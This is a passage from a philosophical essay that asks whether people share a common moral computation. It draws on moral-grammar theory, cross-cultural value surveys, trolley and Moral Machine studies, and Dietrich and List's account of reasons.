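Hauser and colleagues also cite preliminary results from the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, who judged cases about stampeding elephants much as Western internet users judged similar cases about trolleys. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) later found a common pattern of preferences whose strength varied substantially by country, as we would expect if people shared a structure with local settings.

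### What the parameters would be

In a commentary published with the chapter, the philosopher Jesse Prinz objected that it isn't clear what the moral parameters are. People who argue about welfare may be weighing equality against what individuals have earned, and that disagreement doesn't look like two settings of one principle. Researchers could give each disputed policy its own parameter, but then the theory would explain nothing. Cultures also differ over whom one may harm (animals, criminals, outsiders, teenagers undergoing a rite of passage) and how badly. Prinz thinks there would be less variety if moral rules had a small set of possible settings.

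Later reviews have mostly agreed with him about parameters. *Gramática moral universal* (2016) calls the unlimited variation in moral norms a serious problem for the model. *Moral Nativism* (2017) finds little evidence that moral judgment works through principles and parameters, but argues that the ease with which people learn moral rules suggests the brain is somehow prepared for them.

Prinz objects that moral differences are matters of degree, whereas linguistic parameters produce differences in kind. This is a strong objection to treating moral differences as switches but a much weaker one to treating them as weights, because Nora and Omar differ by degree and still follow one procedure. Hauser and colleagues also wrote that their analogy didn't depend on the parameter theory of language.

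Prinz proposes a different explanation of the trolley results, that people learn rules about killing and helping from the emotions of the adults around them. Pushing a man off a bridge arouses strong feelings because it is a typical killing, so the rule against killing outweighs the rule about helping. Throwing a switch is a less typical killing, so the rule about helping often outweighs the rule against killing. If Prinz is right, people don't need an innate moral grammar to judge these cases as they do. They could still meet the parameter criterion, which doesn't require F to be innate, but there would be less reason to expect people raised in very different places to have learned the same F.

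Ron Mallon, another commentator, distinguished a theory that fits people's verdicts from one that describes how they reach them. Shaun Nichols, for example, had suggested that two separate systems could produce verdicts that fit the doctrine of double effect, one that compares good and bad outcomes and another that responds negatively to intended harm. A researcher might then write a single F that matched everyone's verdicts even though nobody's brain computed it. Hauser and colleagues replied that they were looking for principles that operate in people's minds, but couldn't yet tell whether those they had found belonged to a moral faculty or to a more general ability to understand actions.

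The comparison with language also raises a problem for the unity claim. Prinz remarks that nobody starts a war over whether nouns should come before adjectives. An English speaker and a Japanese speaker may share a universal grammar, but neither has put the verb in the wrong place. If Bob and Sally differ in the same way, they run one moral computation and neither has to be mistaken about abortion. But a defender of the unity claim wanted to treat them like two people who give different answers to the same sum, at least one of whom must be wrong. Dwyer says that her approach predicts moral diversity without implying relativism. She could be right if something makes one setting better than another, but that something would have to come from outside the shared grammar.

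### A procedure that fits everyone

Prinz's theory of moral learning shows how easily people can meet the parameter criterion. Let F be the process of learning from punishment and adults' anger in childhood and then using whatever was learned, and let p be a person's entire moral upbringing. If Prinz is right, all humans share F, even two who agree about nothing.

Computer science provides an even more general F. In 1936, Turing described a *universal machine*, U, which can run any program given a description of the program and its input. If p_Bob is Bob's complete moral program, then U(p_Bob, x) is Bob's verdict on x, U(p_Sally, x) is Sally's verdict, and U(p_clip, x) is the paperclip maximizer's output. Bob, Sally and the paperclip maximizer would all share the structure U and differ only in their settings.

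The criterion requires judges to reach their verdicts by computing F. This excludes U only if we describe brains in enough detail to show that Bob's brain doesn't work by reading a description of his morality into a universal machine. At a coarser level, a brain is just a device that changes with experience and can follow almost any set of instructions, given pencil, paper and time.

For a finite list of cases, F can match any judge's verdicts without being a universal machine. It only has to look up each case in a table, with the whole table as the setting. Unless F and p are restricted, the claim that everyone shares a structure is true but uninformative about morality.

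### Which settings to allow

Allowing only a few settings doesn't necessarily limit the verdicts a structure can fit. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (2019) shows how to fit any dataset with one number, though that number may have tens of thousands of digits. For the 32 cases made from five yes-or-no features, we can write 1 for each permitted act and 0 for each forbidden one, then put the digits after a decimal point to get a single number between 0 and 1 that contains every verdict. *Beyond linear regression* (2022) makes the related point that models of the brain with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in what they are able to express.

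The restriction therefore has to limit how much information the settings contain. If Nora's two weights must add up to 1 and each can have only one decimal place, she has 11 possible settings, from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and so at most 11 verdict functions. Someone could still get around this limit by putting the information in F. If F contains the whole programs of both Bob and the paperclip maximizer, and a switch chooses between them, then the two agents share a structure with a single two-way setting.

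To prevent this, we can ask how much a shared structure shortens the description of the people who share it. Suppose each of 1,000 people has a morality that takes 1,000 symbols to describe, and 900 of those symbols are the same for everyone. We can write the common part once and describe them all in 900 + 1,000 × 100 = 100,900 symbols, compared with a million if we describe each person separately. The switch between Bob and the maximizer saves nothing. But this test makes sharing a structure a matter of degree. Bob and the maximizer might well have some planning methods in common, which would save a little, so someone still has to decide how large a saving is enough.

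Another restriction is to allow only settings that a human could acquire through normal development. Hauser (2008) describes cultures as selecting from a range of options that biology provides. This restriction excludes a paperclip maximizer, because no human childhood produces one. But if "normal" covers whatever humans develop, every human meets the restriction automatically, and the unity claim is true by definition. A defender needs to predict in advance that there are moralities no child could learn, as linguists predict that there are languages no child could learn. Prinz doubts that there are many such moralities, because children seem able to acquire moral attitudes towards almost anything. Testing this would require studies of young children, and *Early ethics*, a study of preschoolers, notes that research on trolley cases has rarely included them.

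The word "normal" is also hard to apply to individuals. Hauser and colleagues describe six patients with damage to a part of the brain that links emotion to decisions. The patients judged many cases as other people do, but they were more willing to approve of acts such as throwing a man off a bridge to save five. Some healthy people approve of such acts too. If a patient and a healthy person give the same low weight to harm by physical contact, it would be strange to say that only the healthy person shares our morality because the two acquired that weight in different ways.

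We could instead require every weight to be greater than zero. If the list of considerations includes paperclips alongside harm and loyalty, humans and the maximizer then don't share a structure, because humans give paperclips no weight and the maximizer gives no weight to anything else. This restriction also rules out someone who counts other people's pain in an act's favour. People with only positive weights always agree when one option is better on every count. The angle between their arrows is less than 90 degrees, so if differences between options point equally in all directions, they disagree on fewer than half of all pairs, whereas two people could disagree about everything if negative weights were allowed.

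But the restriction may exclude ordinary humans. Negative utilitarians give no weight to happiness, and Prinz cites research by Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph suggesting that conservatives have rules about purity and hierarchy that liberals lack. A defender could say that liberals give purity a tiny weight, such as 0.000001. But then humans might also give paperclips a tiny weight, and the maximizer might give one to loyalty. Setting a minimum weight would prevent this, but somebody would have to justify the number.

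Whether a weight is negative can also depend on how we describe the considerations. Suppose Nora thinks getting angry at an injustice counts against a person, and Omar thinks it counts in their favour. Their weights for anger have opposite signs. But suppose we replace anger with two considerations, courage and mercy, and an angry response scores +3 on courage and −3 on mercy. If Nora weighs courage at 0.3 and mercy at 0.7, the response scores 0.9 − 2.1 = −1.2 for her. If Omar's weights are the other way round, it scores +1.2 for him. They now share a structure with only positive weights. Someone who wants to find a shared structure can often remove a negative weight by dividing a consideration in this way, so ruling out negative weights excludes little unless an observer fixes the list of considerations before looking at what people disagree about.

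## Evidence on value priorities across cultures

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz derived a list of ten values from what he thought every human group needs. He and his colleagues then asked people around the world how much each value mattered to them. Researchers can use their data to test the popular idea that cultures hold the same values but rank them differently. If that idea is right, cultures may meet the parameter criterion.

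### A circle of values

Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, claims that people in all cultures recognize the same ten values. He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. In order around the circle, they are universalism (concern for everyone's welfare and for nature), benevolence (care for people close to oneself), conformity and tradition, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation (novelty and excitement), and self-direction (thinking and acting for oneself), which is next to universalism.

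If the circle is correct, people who rate power unusually high should also tend to rate achievement high and universalism low. To test this, researchers plot the values as points, placing two values closer together the more positively people's ratings of them correlate, and check whether the points fall in the predicted order.

In Schwartz's original survey, people rate 56 or 57 items, such as social justice, as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7. In a later version, they read short descriptions of other people and say how similar each person is to them. Some people give high ratings to everything, so GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends subtracting a person's average rating from each of their ratings to get centred scores. If Nora and Omar both rate power at 4, but her average is 5 and his is 3, their centred scores for power are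 −1 and +1, so power is a higher priority for him than for her.

The circle fits many countries, though not equally well. Strack and Dobewall started from an earlier finding in European surveys that it fits "somewhat less well in less developed societies", and proposed an impartial measure of how universal it is. But in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave 9,590 people in China a questionnaire based on a refined list of 19 values and found that it measured all 19 consistently.

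Even a perfect fit would be weak evidence of a shared moral procedure. Someone who spends most of her time trying to outdo her colleagues has little left for helping them, whatever she thinks is right. Part of the conflict between achievement and benevolence may therefore come from limits on time and money that everyone faces.

### Nearly the same ranking

In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) compared average value ratings from 13 representative or nearly representative samples, as well as from about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and about 19,000 students in 54. In the representative samples, benevolence ranked first and self-direction and universalism tied for second, followed in order by security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, tradition and power. Teachers and students produced similar rankings, also with benevolence first and power last.

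For each nation, Schwartz and Bardi calculated the correlation between its average ratings and those of the other nations. The average correlation was between 0.90 and 0.92 in all three sets of samples. This agreement is impressive, but two nations may agree less with each other than with the average. If each correlates at 0.92 with the average, their correlation with each other could be as low as about 0.69, because they may depart from the average in opposite directions.

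The main exception was sub-Saharan Africa. Every black African sample of teachers and students ranked conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little importance. Students in Fiji and the Philippines showed the same pattern. African students' ratings correlated at 0.94 with those of other African nations but at only 0.73 with the worldwide average. This looks like a real difference in weights, but part of it may come from the questionnaire working badly in some places. Schwartz and Bardi also found six samples, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, in which people's answers didn't clearly separate some of the ten values.

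Schwartz and Bardi explain the shared ranking by what societies need. A group whose members don't help each other is likely to break up, so parents everywhere teach children to be helpful and honest. If this explanation is right, people everywhere could share the ranking while running different moral computations, since any group that depended on cooperation would have to teach much the same priorities.

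The survey also covers more than morality. People rate what guides their lives, and someone who rates stimulation low may simply dislike surprises. Respondents give no verdicts, so their ratings can't show how much benevolence they would give up for security if they had to choose.

### Countries and individuals

A national average can hide disagreement within a country. If half the people in a country rate self-direction 7 and security 3, and the other half do the reverse, both values average 5. A second country with the same split would have the same averages, though nobody in either country would value the two equally.

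Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, asked how much value priorities vary between countries and how much people within a country share them. They used three sets of surveys, the largest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement across countries, which they take to refute strong claims that culture determines values. Only conformity showed a pattern that made it a good candidate for measuring a culture's shared outlook.

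The usual measure of such differences is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of all the variation in people's answers that lies between countries:

intraclass correlation = variance between countries / (variance between countries + variance within countries).

If this share is 10%, the typical gap between two people from different countries is only about 5% larger than the gap between two people from the same country (√(100/90) ≈ 1.05). At 31%, it is about 20% larger.

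These small shares are good evidence against the idea that each culture has its own morality, but they support the unity claim much less. If little of the variation lies between countries, most of it lies between people in the same country, so Bob and Sally may disagree about abortion even if they are next-door neighbours.

The share of variation explained by country also depends on the subject. *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* (Palikot, Haas and Kryś, 2025) analysed answers to 243 questions from 87,882 people in 59 countries. Country accounted for 31% of the variation in answers about sexuality and 26% for religion, but only 9% for science and technology. People everywhere gave similar answers about the importance of family.

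The World Values Survey, the source of these data, asks for moral verdicts on sexuality, such as whether divorce is ever justifiable. Countries with similar general priorities can still differ widely on particular moral questions. Their people may combine the same values with different religious beliefs, or they may care about something that Schwartz's ten broad categories don't pick out. We can't tell which from the survey percentages.

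### Whether the questions measure the same thing

All these comparisons assume that people in different countries are answering the same question. Psychologists test this assumption by checking for *measurement invariance*. They treat an answer as the result of an underlying value that nobody can observe directly:

answer = *a* + *b* × *v* + error.

Here *v* is how strongly the person holds the value. The *loading*, *b*, is how much the answer changes with *v*, and the *intercept*, *a*, is the expected answer when *v* is zero. A value measured this way is called a *factor*, and researchers usually measure each factor with several questions. The test has three steps.

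| Step | What must match across groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which factor | The general pattern of values |
| Metric | The loadings, *b*, as well | How strongly each value is related to other things |
| Scalar | The intercepts, *a*, as well | Average levels of each value |

Suppose Finns and Greeks value benevolence equally, with *v* at 2 and a loading of 1 in both countries. If the translation makes helping people sound slightly nobler in Greek, the intercept might be 2 in Greece and 1 in Finland. The average answer would then be 4 in Greece and 3 in Finland, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that Greeks value benevolence more.

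*Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reviews how a 21-question version of Schwartz's questionnaire performed in the European Social Survey. At the first step, researchers had to merge some neighbouring values, which left only seven. Those seven passed the second step but failed the third, so comparisons of country averages, such as the claim that one country values security more than another, may not be meaningful. Researchers can relax the test by letting loadings and intercepts differ slightly between groups, but then they have to decide how much difference to tolerate.

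Unequal intercepts can also affect rankings within a country. If the questions about benevolence sound more attractive than those about power in every language, benevolence will rank higher everywhere, even among people who hold the two values equally. Schwartz and Bardi tested whether the choice of items mattered by randomly splitting each value's items into two halves, 20 times. The results from the two halves had an average correlation of 0.82. This rules out a ranking that depends on a few odd items, but not a general tendency for people to rate kind-sounding items highly. Behaviour provides better evidence. People's stated priorities predict how they vote and whether they cooperate, for example, so they aren't just claiming to hold the values they rate highly.

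The third step illustrates a general problem with claims that people weight values differently. An observer can attribute two people's different answers to *v* only after showing that they share *a* and *b*. But sharing *a* and *b* means just that the questions work the same way for both people. Their answers still don't show how either of them combines values when judging a case.

### Runaway cars and trolleys

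To see how people combine considerations, researchers have to ask for verdicts. In the Moral Machine experiment, published by Edmond Awad and colleagues in 2018, visitors to a website made about 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The cases varied nine features, including the number of people, their age, sex and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. Overall, visitors most strongly favoured sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

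The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in a group of largely Latin American countries than elsewhere. These look like differences in weights, but that is almost the only kind of difference the experiment could have shown, because its designers chose the nine features and each visitor had to pick one group or the other. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray later let people say that the car should treat both groups equally, most chose that option for features such as sex and social status. A small weight in the original data may therefore come from people who thought a feature shouldn't count at all.

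Awad and colleagues used the same website to study how 70,000 people in 42 countries judged three trolley cases. On average, 81% would divert the trolley in the switch case, 72% would divert it onto a loop where a man's body stops it, and 51% would push the man in the footbridge case. The order was the same in every country, though the percentages varied widely. Awad and colleagues suggest that a common cognitive structure explains the order.

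As with the answers about Ned and Oscar, the order need not hold for each person. In a country with exactly these averages, at least 53% of people would give the same answer to the switch and loop cases, so a minority who answer them differently could produce the universal pattern.

The differences between countries also need not come from differences in moral weights. People were less willing to sacrifice anyone in countries where it is hard to replace old friends with new ones. Earlier studies, mostly in Western countries, had found that people distrust those who approve of such sacrifices. Awad and colleagues suggest that where lost friends are hard to replace, people may hide their approval or never come to approve. If they hide it, their answers understate the weight they give to saving lives.

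Of the roughly 20,000 visitors who gave details about themselves, 75% were men and 73% had been to college. *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries*, which covers 95 countries, finds that more educated people are culturally closer to Western populations. Online samples, and Schwartz and Bardi's samples of teachers and students, may therefore make cultures look more alike than they are.

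Winking and Koster (2021), in *Small-scale utilitarianism*, tested the trolley cases in a village of about 350 Mayangna and Miskito people in Nicaragua, most of whom farm for their own food. They added versions in which a man can shut a gate to turn a cattle stampede away from five people and towards one, or push someone into the animals' path. In their first study, 94% of villagers said they would shut the gate and 62% said they would push someone. In a second study, villagers rated the trolley acts on a five-point scale, and diverting the trolley (3.70) scored only slightly higher than pushing the man (3.64). The villagers also rated harmful actions no worse than letting the same harm happen.

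Many villagers volunteered reasons. One said that five deaths would be "a great cost to the community", because burying five people is a lot of work. Others mentioned the children left behind, or said that the Mayangna were few. The concern about burials looks like a familiar consideration, the consequences of an act, applied to a different way of life, though a Westerner might never think of it. The villagers' readiness to push the man suggests that they gave little weight to the objection to using someone as a means.

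Both studies were small. In the first, the share of people refusing to act rose from 8.5% to 27.7% between rounds among the 47 who took part in both. Small societies also differ in their judgments. The Yali of Papua, Indonesia, rarely chose to sacrifice one person for five, though they may have feared revenge from the victim's relatives.

### Helping kin and dividing fairly

Oliver Scott Curry, an anthropologist, argues that morality consists of ways to solve problems of cooperation. With Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse, he listed seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing resources fairly and respecting property. In 2019 they reported that anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies contained 962 passages showing whether people thought one of these behaviours good or bad. In 961 of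 them, people thought it good. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where people admired someone who stole openly as a show of strength.

Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the work to 256 societies, using a computer to count words related to the seven behaviours in passages about morality. They again found most of the seven in most societies. Word counts are weaker evidence than a reader's judgment of what people approved of, but this finding makes it less likely that the first 60 societies were exceptional.

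This is some of the best evidence that humans share considerations and that these count in the same direction nearly everywhere, but it doesn't show that they carry the same weight. Every society could approve of both helping relatives and dealing fairly with strangers, yet disagree about whether Bob's brother may lie to a customer. The exception from Chuuk fits this, since it arose where respect for property conflicted with bravery. The researchers also looked only for behaviour on their list, so they couldn't have discovered a moral consideration unrelated to cooperation.

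### Harm done by accident

Some differences between cultures seem to involve more than the weight people give to each value. In their 2016 comparison of ten societies, Barrett and colleagues told people about acts such as taking someone else's bag at a market, either to steal it or because the person thought it was his own. In Los Angeles and a Ukrainian town, people judged the deliberate act much more harshly. On Yasawa, an island in Fiji, intentions made little difference to people's judgments. Among the Hadza of Tanzania and the Himba of Namibia, people judged poisoning a water supply extremely bad whether or not it was deliberate.

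Two different procedures could take intentions into account. Suppose one judge scores badness from 0 to 10 by taking the harm done and adding 4 if the act was deliberate. Another counts the harm only if the act was deliberate. The harm is 3 for the bag and 9 for the poisoned water.

| | Bag: accident | Bag: deliberate | Water: accident | Water: deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adds 4 for intention** | 3 | 7 | 9 | 10 (top of the scale) |
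| **Counts only deliberate harm** | 0 | 3 | 0 | 9 |

For the first judge, intention makes a difference of 4 points for the bag but only 1 for the water, because her score can't go above 10. An observer who saw only her verdicts on the water might conclude that she hardly cared about intentions. For the second judge, intention matters more as the harm grows. To show that two societies use different procedures, researchers would have to compare such patterns across many cases, using harms small enough that scores stay below the maximum.

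Barrett and colleagues also asked about other excuses, such as acting out of necessity. People in every society studied took intentions or excuses into account to some degree, though societies differed over which ones counted and for which offences. Societies may weigh these factors differently or use different procedures to reach moral judgments, and the results fit the first explanation at least as well as the second.

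A later experiment by Rita McNamara and colleagues (2019) helps explain the judgments of people in Yasawa, who normally avoid guessing at what others are thinking. Yasawans judged harmful accidents more harshly than failed attempts to do harm. But when the researchers first got them to think about thoughts, they judged the failed attempts more harshly. So Yasawans can evidently count intentions against a person, but usually don't. We could say that they give intentions a low weight, which the experiment raised, or that they use a procedure that includes intentions only when something draws attention to them. The change might also be a framing effect, since the experimenters changed the verdicts without changing the facts of the cases.

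### Links between moral foundations

Jonathan Haidt and others developed *moral foundations theory*, which originally explained moral judgment in terms of five basic concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Mohammad Atari and colleagues (2023) revised its questionnaire using data from 25 populations. They found that fairness combined two separate concerns, equality and proportionality (people getting what they have earned). Two people who say they value fairness may therefore have different considerations in mind.

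Atari and colleagues also studied how the six concerns are linked. They built a network that connected two concerns if people who scored high on one tended to score either high or low on the other, after controlling for the remaining four. Different concerns were central to the network in different populations. This looks like a difference in structure because it involves how the concerns relate to each other, not just how highly people rate them.

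But the links describe how concerns vary together across people, and they needn't reflect how any one person reasons. Suppose everyone in two countries judges acts by adding up the six concerns, but people weight the concerns differently. In one country, the same churches teach both purity and respect for authority, so people who weight one heavily usually weight the other heavily too. In the other country, different institutions teach them, and the two weights are unrelated. The networks would differ even though everyone followed the same procedure. To find a difference in procedure, researchers would have to give each person many cases in which purity and authority varied separately, and check whether the effect of one on that person's verdict depended on the other.

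## Responding to the same reasons

In Curry's survey of 60 societies, people almost always approved of the same seven kinds of cooperation, though they may have weighted them very differently. On a looser criterion of sameness, the weights don't matter:

A and B run the same moral computation if and only if the same considerations count for both of them, in the same direction.

Nora and Omar meet this criterion, because both think that avoiding harm and being loyal count in an act's favour. They would still meet it even if they disagreed about every hard choice between the two.

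The criterion should cover whatever a person would count as a reason after understanding it, not only what they have already thought of, because Yudkowsky's moral computation includes the arguments that would sway them. For example, one Nicaraguan villager mentioned the work of burying five people. Most Westerners would never think of that, but many would accept it as a reason once they heard it. Ruth's case is still a difficulty, because which argument she dismisses depends on which one she heard first.

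### What matters and how it is ranked

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, give a precise account of reasons. They describe a moral theory by stating which properties of the options matter in each context, and how sets of those properties rank against each other. Let N(K) be the properties that matter in context K, and N(x, K) those of them that option x has. Writing S ≽ T when set S ranks at least as high as set T, their rule is:

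x is permissible in K if and only if N(x, K) ≽ N(y, K) for every available option y.

Suppose someone can either keep a promise to visit a friend or break it to drive an injured stranger to hospital. If only promises and harm matter, the choice depends on how {keeps a promise} ranks against {prevents harm}. Nora ranks {prevents harm} higher and Omar ranks {keeps a promise} higher, so they have the same N but different rankings.

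Dietrich and List wrote about theories, but List also presents the approach as a model of the reasons behind people's choices. A property counts in favour of an act if adding it to a set raises the set's rank, and against the act if adding it lowers the set's rank. Two people meet the criterion if N is the same for both in every context and no property counts in favour of an act for one person and against it for the other.

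The criterion rules out most rankings but still allows many. Three properties form eight possible sets, which can be ranked without ties in 8! = 40,320 ways. If every property always counts in favour, only 48 of those rankings remain. With four properties, 1,680,384 rankings remain, and the criterion treats people with any of these rankings as running the same computation.

People with the same reasons may not combine them in the same way. Dietrich and List compare two theories on which all that matters is which rights the agent would violate. One permits whichever option violates the fewest rights. The other permits only options that violate none, so it forbids every option if each violates at least one right. A defender of the parameter criterion might call this a difference in structure, but it makes no difference under the same-reasons criterion.

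Knowing someone's reasons can also show that an apparent mistake isn't one. Dietrich and List discuss an example inspired by the philosopher Larry Temkin. An official would rather save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment than cure one young person of a terminal illness. She would rather save several billion people from a very slight impairment than help the 10,000. But she would rather cure the young person than save the billions from the very slight impairment.

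One ranking can explain all three of her choices, even though her preferences go in a circle and an observer might think she made a mistake. Suppose the cure produces a total benefit of 5,000, the middle option 10,000, and sparing billions of people a very slight impairment 15,000. She prefers larger totals, except that she ranks any disrespectful option below every respectful one. She thinks it is disrespectful to let someone die in order to spare others a very slight impairment, so helping the billions is disrespectful only when she could cure the illness instead. If all three options were available, she would choose the middle one.

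### Harm, or harm to Bob's brother

The same verdicts can come from different reasons, and Dietrich and List use egoism as an example. On one version, only Bob's welfare matters when Bob is choosing, and only Sally's matters when Sally is. On another, only the chooser's own welfare matters, whoever is choosing. Both versions give the same verdicts, but if Bob and Sally are both egoists, they have different reasons on the first version and the same reason on the second.

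Bob's indulgence towards his brother raises the same question. If we describe considerations coarsely, Bob and Sally both count harm against an act. A finer description might include "harms the agent's own relative", which Bob counts separately and Sally doesn't. A still finer one might include "harms Bob's brother", which perhaps only Bob would count.

An observer can narrow down Bob's reason by asking him about other people's brothers. If Bob thinks Sally may excuse her own brother's lies, his reason concerns relatives in general, and Sally might come to accept it. If he thinks everyone should be lenient with *his* brother, few people would share his reason.

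This helps with Bob, but someone who is free to choose the properties can make almost any two people match. Dietrich and List show that any theory on which different things matter in different contexts can be rewritten so that the same things matter in every context, without changing any verdict. The context can include who is choosing, so Bob's and Sally's lists could become one long list, with entries such as "helps a relative when the agent is Bob".

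If any property could count as a reason, properties such as "is option x in context K" would fit any set of verdicts, just as a lookup table does. Dietrich and List conclude that we have to decide which properties are candidates before asking what someone's reasons are. They suggest preferring properties that are natural, simple or salient to humans. That seems sensible, but if humans find the same properties salient, the choice already assumes something humans have in common.

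### When breaking the law counts in favour

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy holds that a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or may even count on the other side. In a passage that Dietrich and List quote, he says that an act's being illegal usually counts against doing it, but can count in favour if the law interferes in private life and breaking it is a way to protest.

Dietrich and List call a ranking *separable* if adding the same new properties to two sets never changes which of them ranks higher. The ranking in Dancy's example isn't separable. Let L be "is illegal" and V be "is nobody else's business". Nora might rank an act with neither property above one with only L, but rank an act with both properties above one with only V. Adding V to both sets then reverses their order.

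The criterion can allow for this if we compare people context by context. If Nora and Sally both think that illegality counts in favour of an act exactly when the law is intrusive, they share a reason whose direction depends on the context. If Omar thinks illegality always counts against an act, he shares Nora's reason in most contexts, but not where the law is intrusive.

We could also split L into "breaks a fair law" and "defies an intrusive law", much as we split anger into courage and mercy. Neither property would then change direction for Nora, but she and Omar would still differ about defying intrusive laws. Dietrich and List show that we can always remove such changes of direction by redefining the properties, though often only with very artificial ones.

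If Dancy is right that considerations in general can count for an act in one context and against it in another, it is hard to learn a person's reasons from a few examples. An observer who found that Bob and Sally both count illegality against tax fraud couldn't assume that they both count it against a protest. Checking their reasons in every context could take as long as checking their verdicts on every case.

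### The husband who doesn't care

A person's reasons for acting may depend on what he already cares about. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from his existing motivations could lead him to do it. He discussed a man who treats his wife badly and cares about nothing that would lead him to stop. Williams thought we could call this man selfish or brutal, but could not truly say that he has a reason to treat her better. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon disagreed. He thought the wife's suffering gives the husband a reason whether or not he can see it, and that failing to see it is a defect in him.

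If Scanlon is right, the criterion has to be about what people treat as a reason, not the reasons they *have*. The wife's suffering would be a reason for her husband as much as for Sally, whether or not he and Sally think alike. Understanding someone else's reason isn't enough, since a paperclip maximizer could know that pain counts against an act for Sally without giving pain any weight itself.

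Williams's view suggests a test for what a person would come to treat as a reason, which is whether he would reach it by deliberating from what he cares about now. Williams included imagination in deliberation, so the man who turned against slavery after imagining himself as the slave passes. The husband fails by stipulation. Scanlon could accept that the husband fails and still say that he is mistaken about his reasons. On the same-reasons criterion, the husband's moral computation differs from Sally's, but showing that his is the defective one would take a further argument.

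### Levers, pushes and explanations

Verdicts don't reveal why a person reached them, so we might ask people for their reasons. *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) compared the reasons people gave with the factors that affected their verdicts. The 332 people in the main analysis rated cases online from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). The cases came in pairs that differed in a single factor.

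In one case, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge into the path of a runaway boxcar, which slows the boxcar and saves five people. Frank does the same by pushing the man. Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling, but lets him fall. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops a man in front of it. Comparing Evan with Frank tests whether physical contact matters, with Jeff tests action against omission, and with Dennis tests harm as a means against harm as a side effect.

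On average, people judged harm worse when it involved contact, when someone caused it by acting, and when it was a means to an end. The difference was significant in 17 of the 18 pairs. Cushman and colleagues then showed people pairs they had judged this way and asked them to explain their judgments.

| What differed between the cases | Adequate explanation | Unsure how to explain | Denied any moral difference |
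|---|---|---|---|
| Action or omission | 81% | 5% | 2% |
| Contact or no contact | 60% | 4% | 13% |
| Means or side effect | 32% | 22% | 17% |

So asking people for their reasons works fairly well for action and omission but badly for means and side effects. The answers also show that "counts for her" is ambiguous. Someone may rate Frank's act worse than Evan's and then deny that the two differ morally. Contact affects her verdicts, but she doesn't accept it as a reason. A list of everything that affects her verdicts would have to include the wording of the question, because framing affects them too, but a list of only the reasons she accepts may leave out something that regularly determines what she condemns.

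As with Ned and Oscar, the average ratings don't tell us how many people each factor affects.

Some of these factors may affect verdicts only indirectly. Cushman and Young (2011) found evidence that the action/omission and means/side-effect distinctions change people's non-moral judgments about a case, which then change their moral verdicts. Suppose Bob thinks Evan caused a death and Jeff didn't, while Sally thinks both did. Bob and Sally could both treat causing a death as a reason against an act, and disagree only about what counts as causing one.

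### Julie and Mark

Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy suggested in 2000 that people sometimes condemn an act without a reason. They told 31 students about Julie and Mark, adult siblings who decide to have sex once. The siblings use contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. At first 20% of the students said this was OK. After an interviewer challenged the others' reasons, pointing out that nobody was harmed, still only 32% did. Haidt reports that many people eventually say they can't explain why it's wrong but just know it is. He and his colleagues called this *moral dumbfounding*.

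Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argue that people do have reasons but stop mentioning them. They repeated the interview with 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved. None of the 19 who heard the counterargument changed their verdict, and 15 of the 21 agreed at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt the act was wrong. But all 21 said they couldn't believe that it would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer asked why they had dropped their reasons about harm, most said they had felt pressured or thought they were supposed to assume no harm would occur.

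In another study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason to condemn the siblings. Only 14 of 53 students believed that the act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 had condemned the siblings. After an interview, only one still condemned them and couldn't resolve the inconsistency. Royzman and colleagues put the rate of dumbfounding at 1 in 53, but 1 in 14 is a fairer, though very rough, figure because the other 39 students had a reason available and couldn't have counted as dumbfounded.

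This is good evidence that most of the students had reasons, but not that those reasons produced their verdicts. As with the essays about executions, people may condemn an act first and then come to expect harm from it. Royzman and colleagues accept that this may have happened. *Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, cites a report by Haidt and Björklund that giving people an extra mental task made them more dumbfounded without changing their verdicts. We would expect this if people look for reasons after reaching a verdict, but it may also be that distracted people have reasons and struggle to put them into words.

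The reasons people give can depend on how many times someone asks them why. In the study of 53 students, some thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even if it harms nobody. When asked for a further reason, about 71% of these students mentioned wider bad consequences. Asking a second time would therefore change an observer's view of what they cared about from rules to consequences.

### Whether reasons change minds

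We could also give people new reasons and see whether their verdicts change. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (2018), Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues had people choose between two options in a moral dilemma and then read reasons for their choice, reasons against it, or both. Most people kept their original choice whichever reasons they read. They also tended to rate reasons that supported their choice as better.

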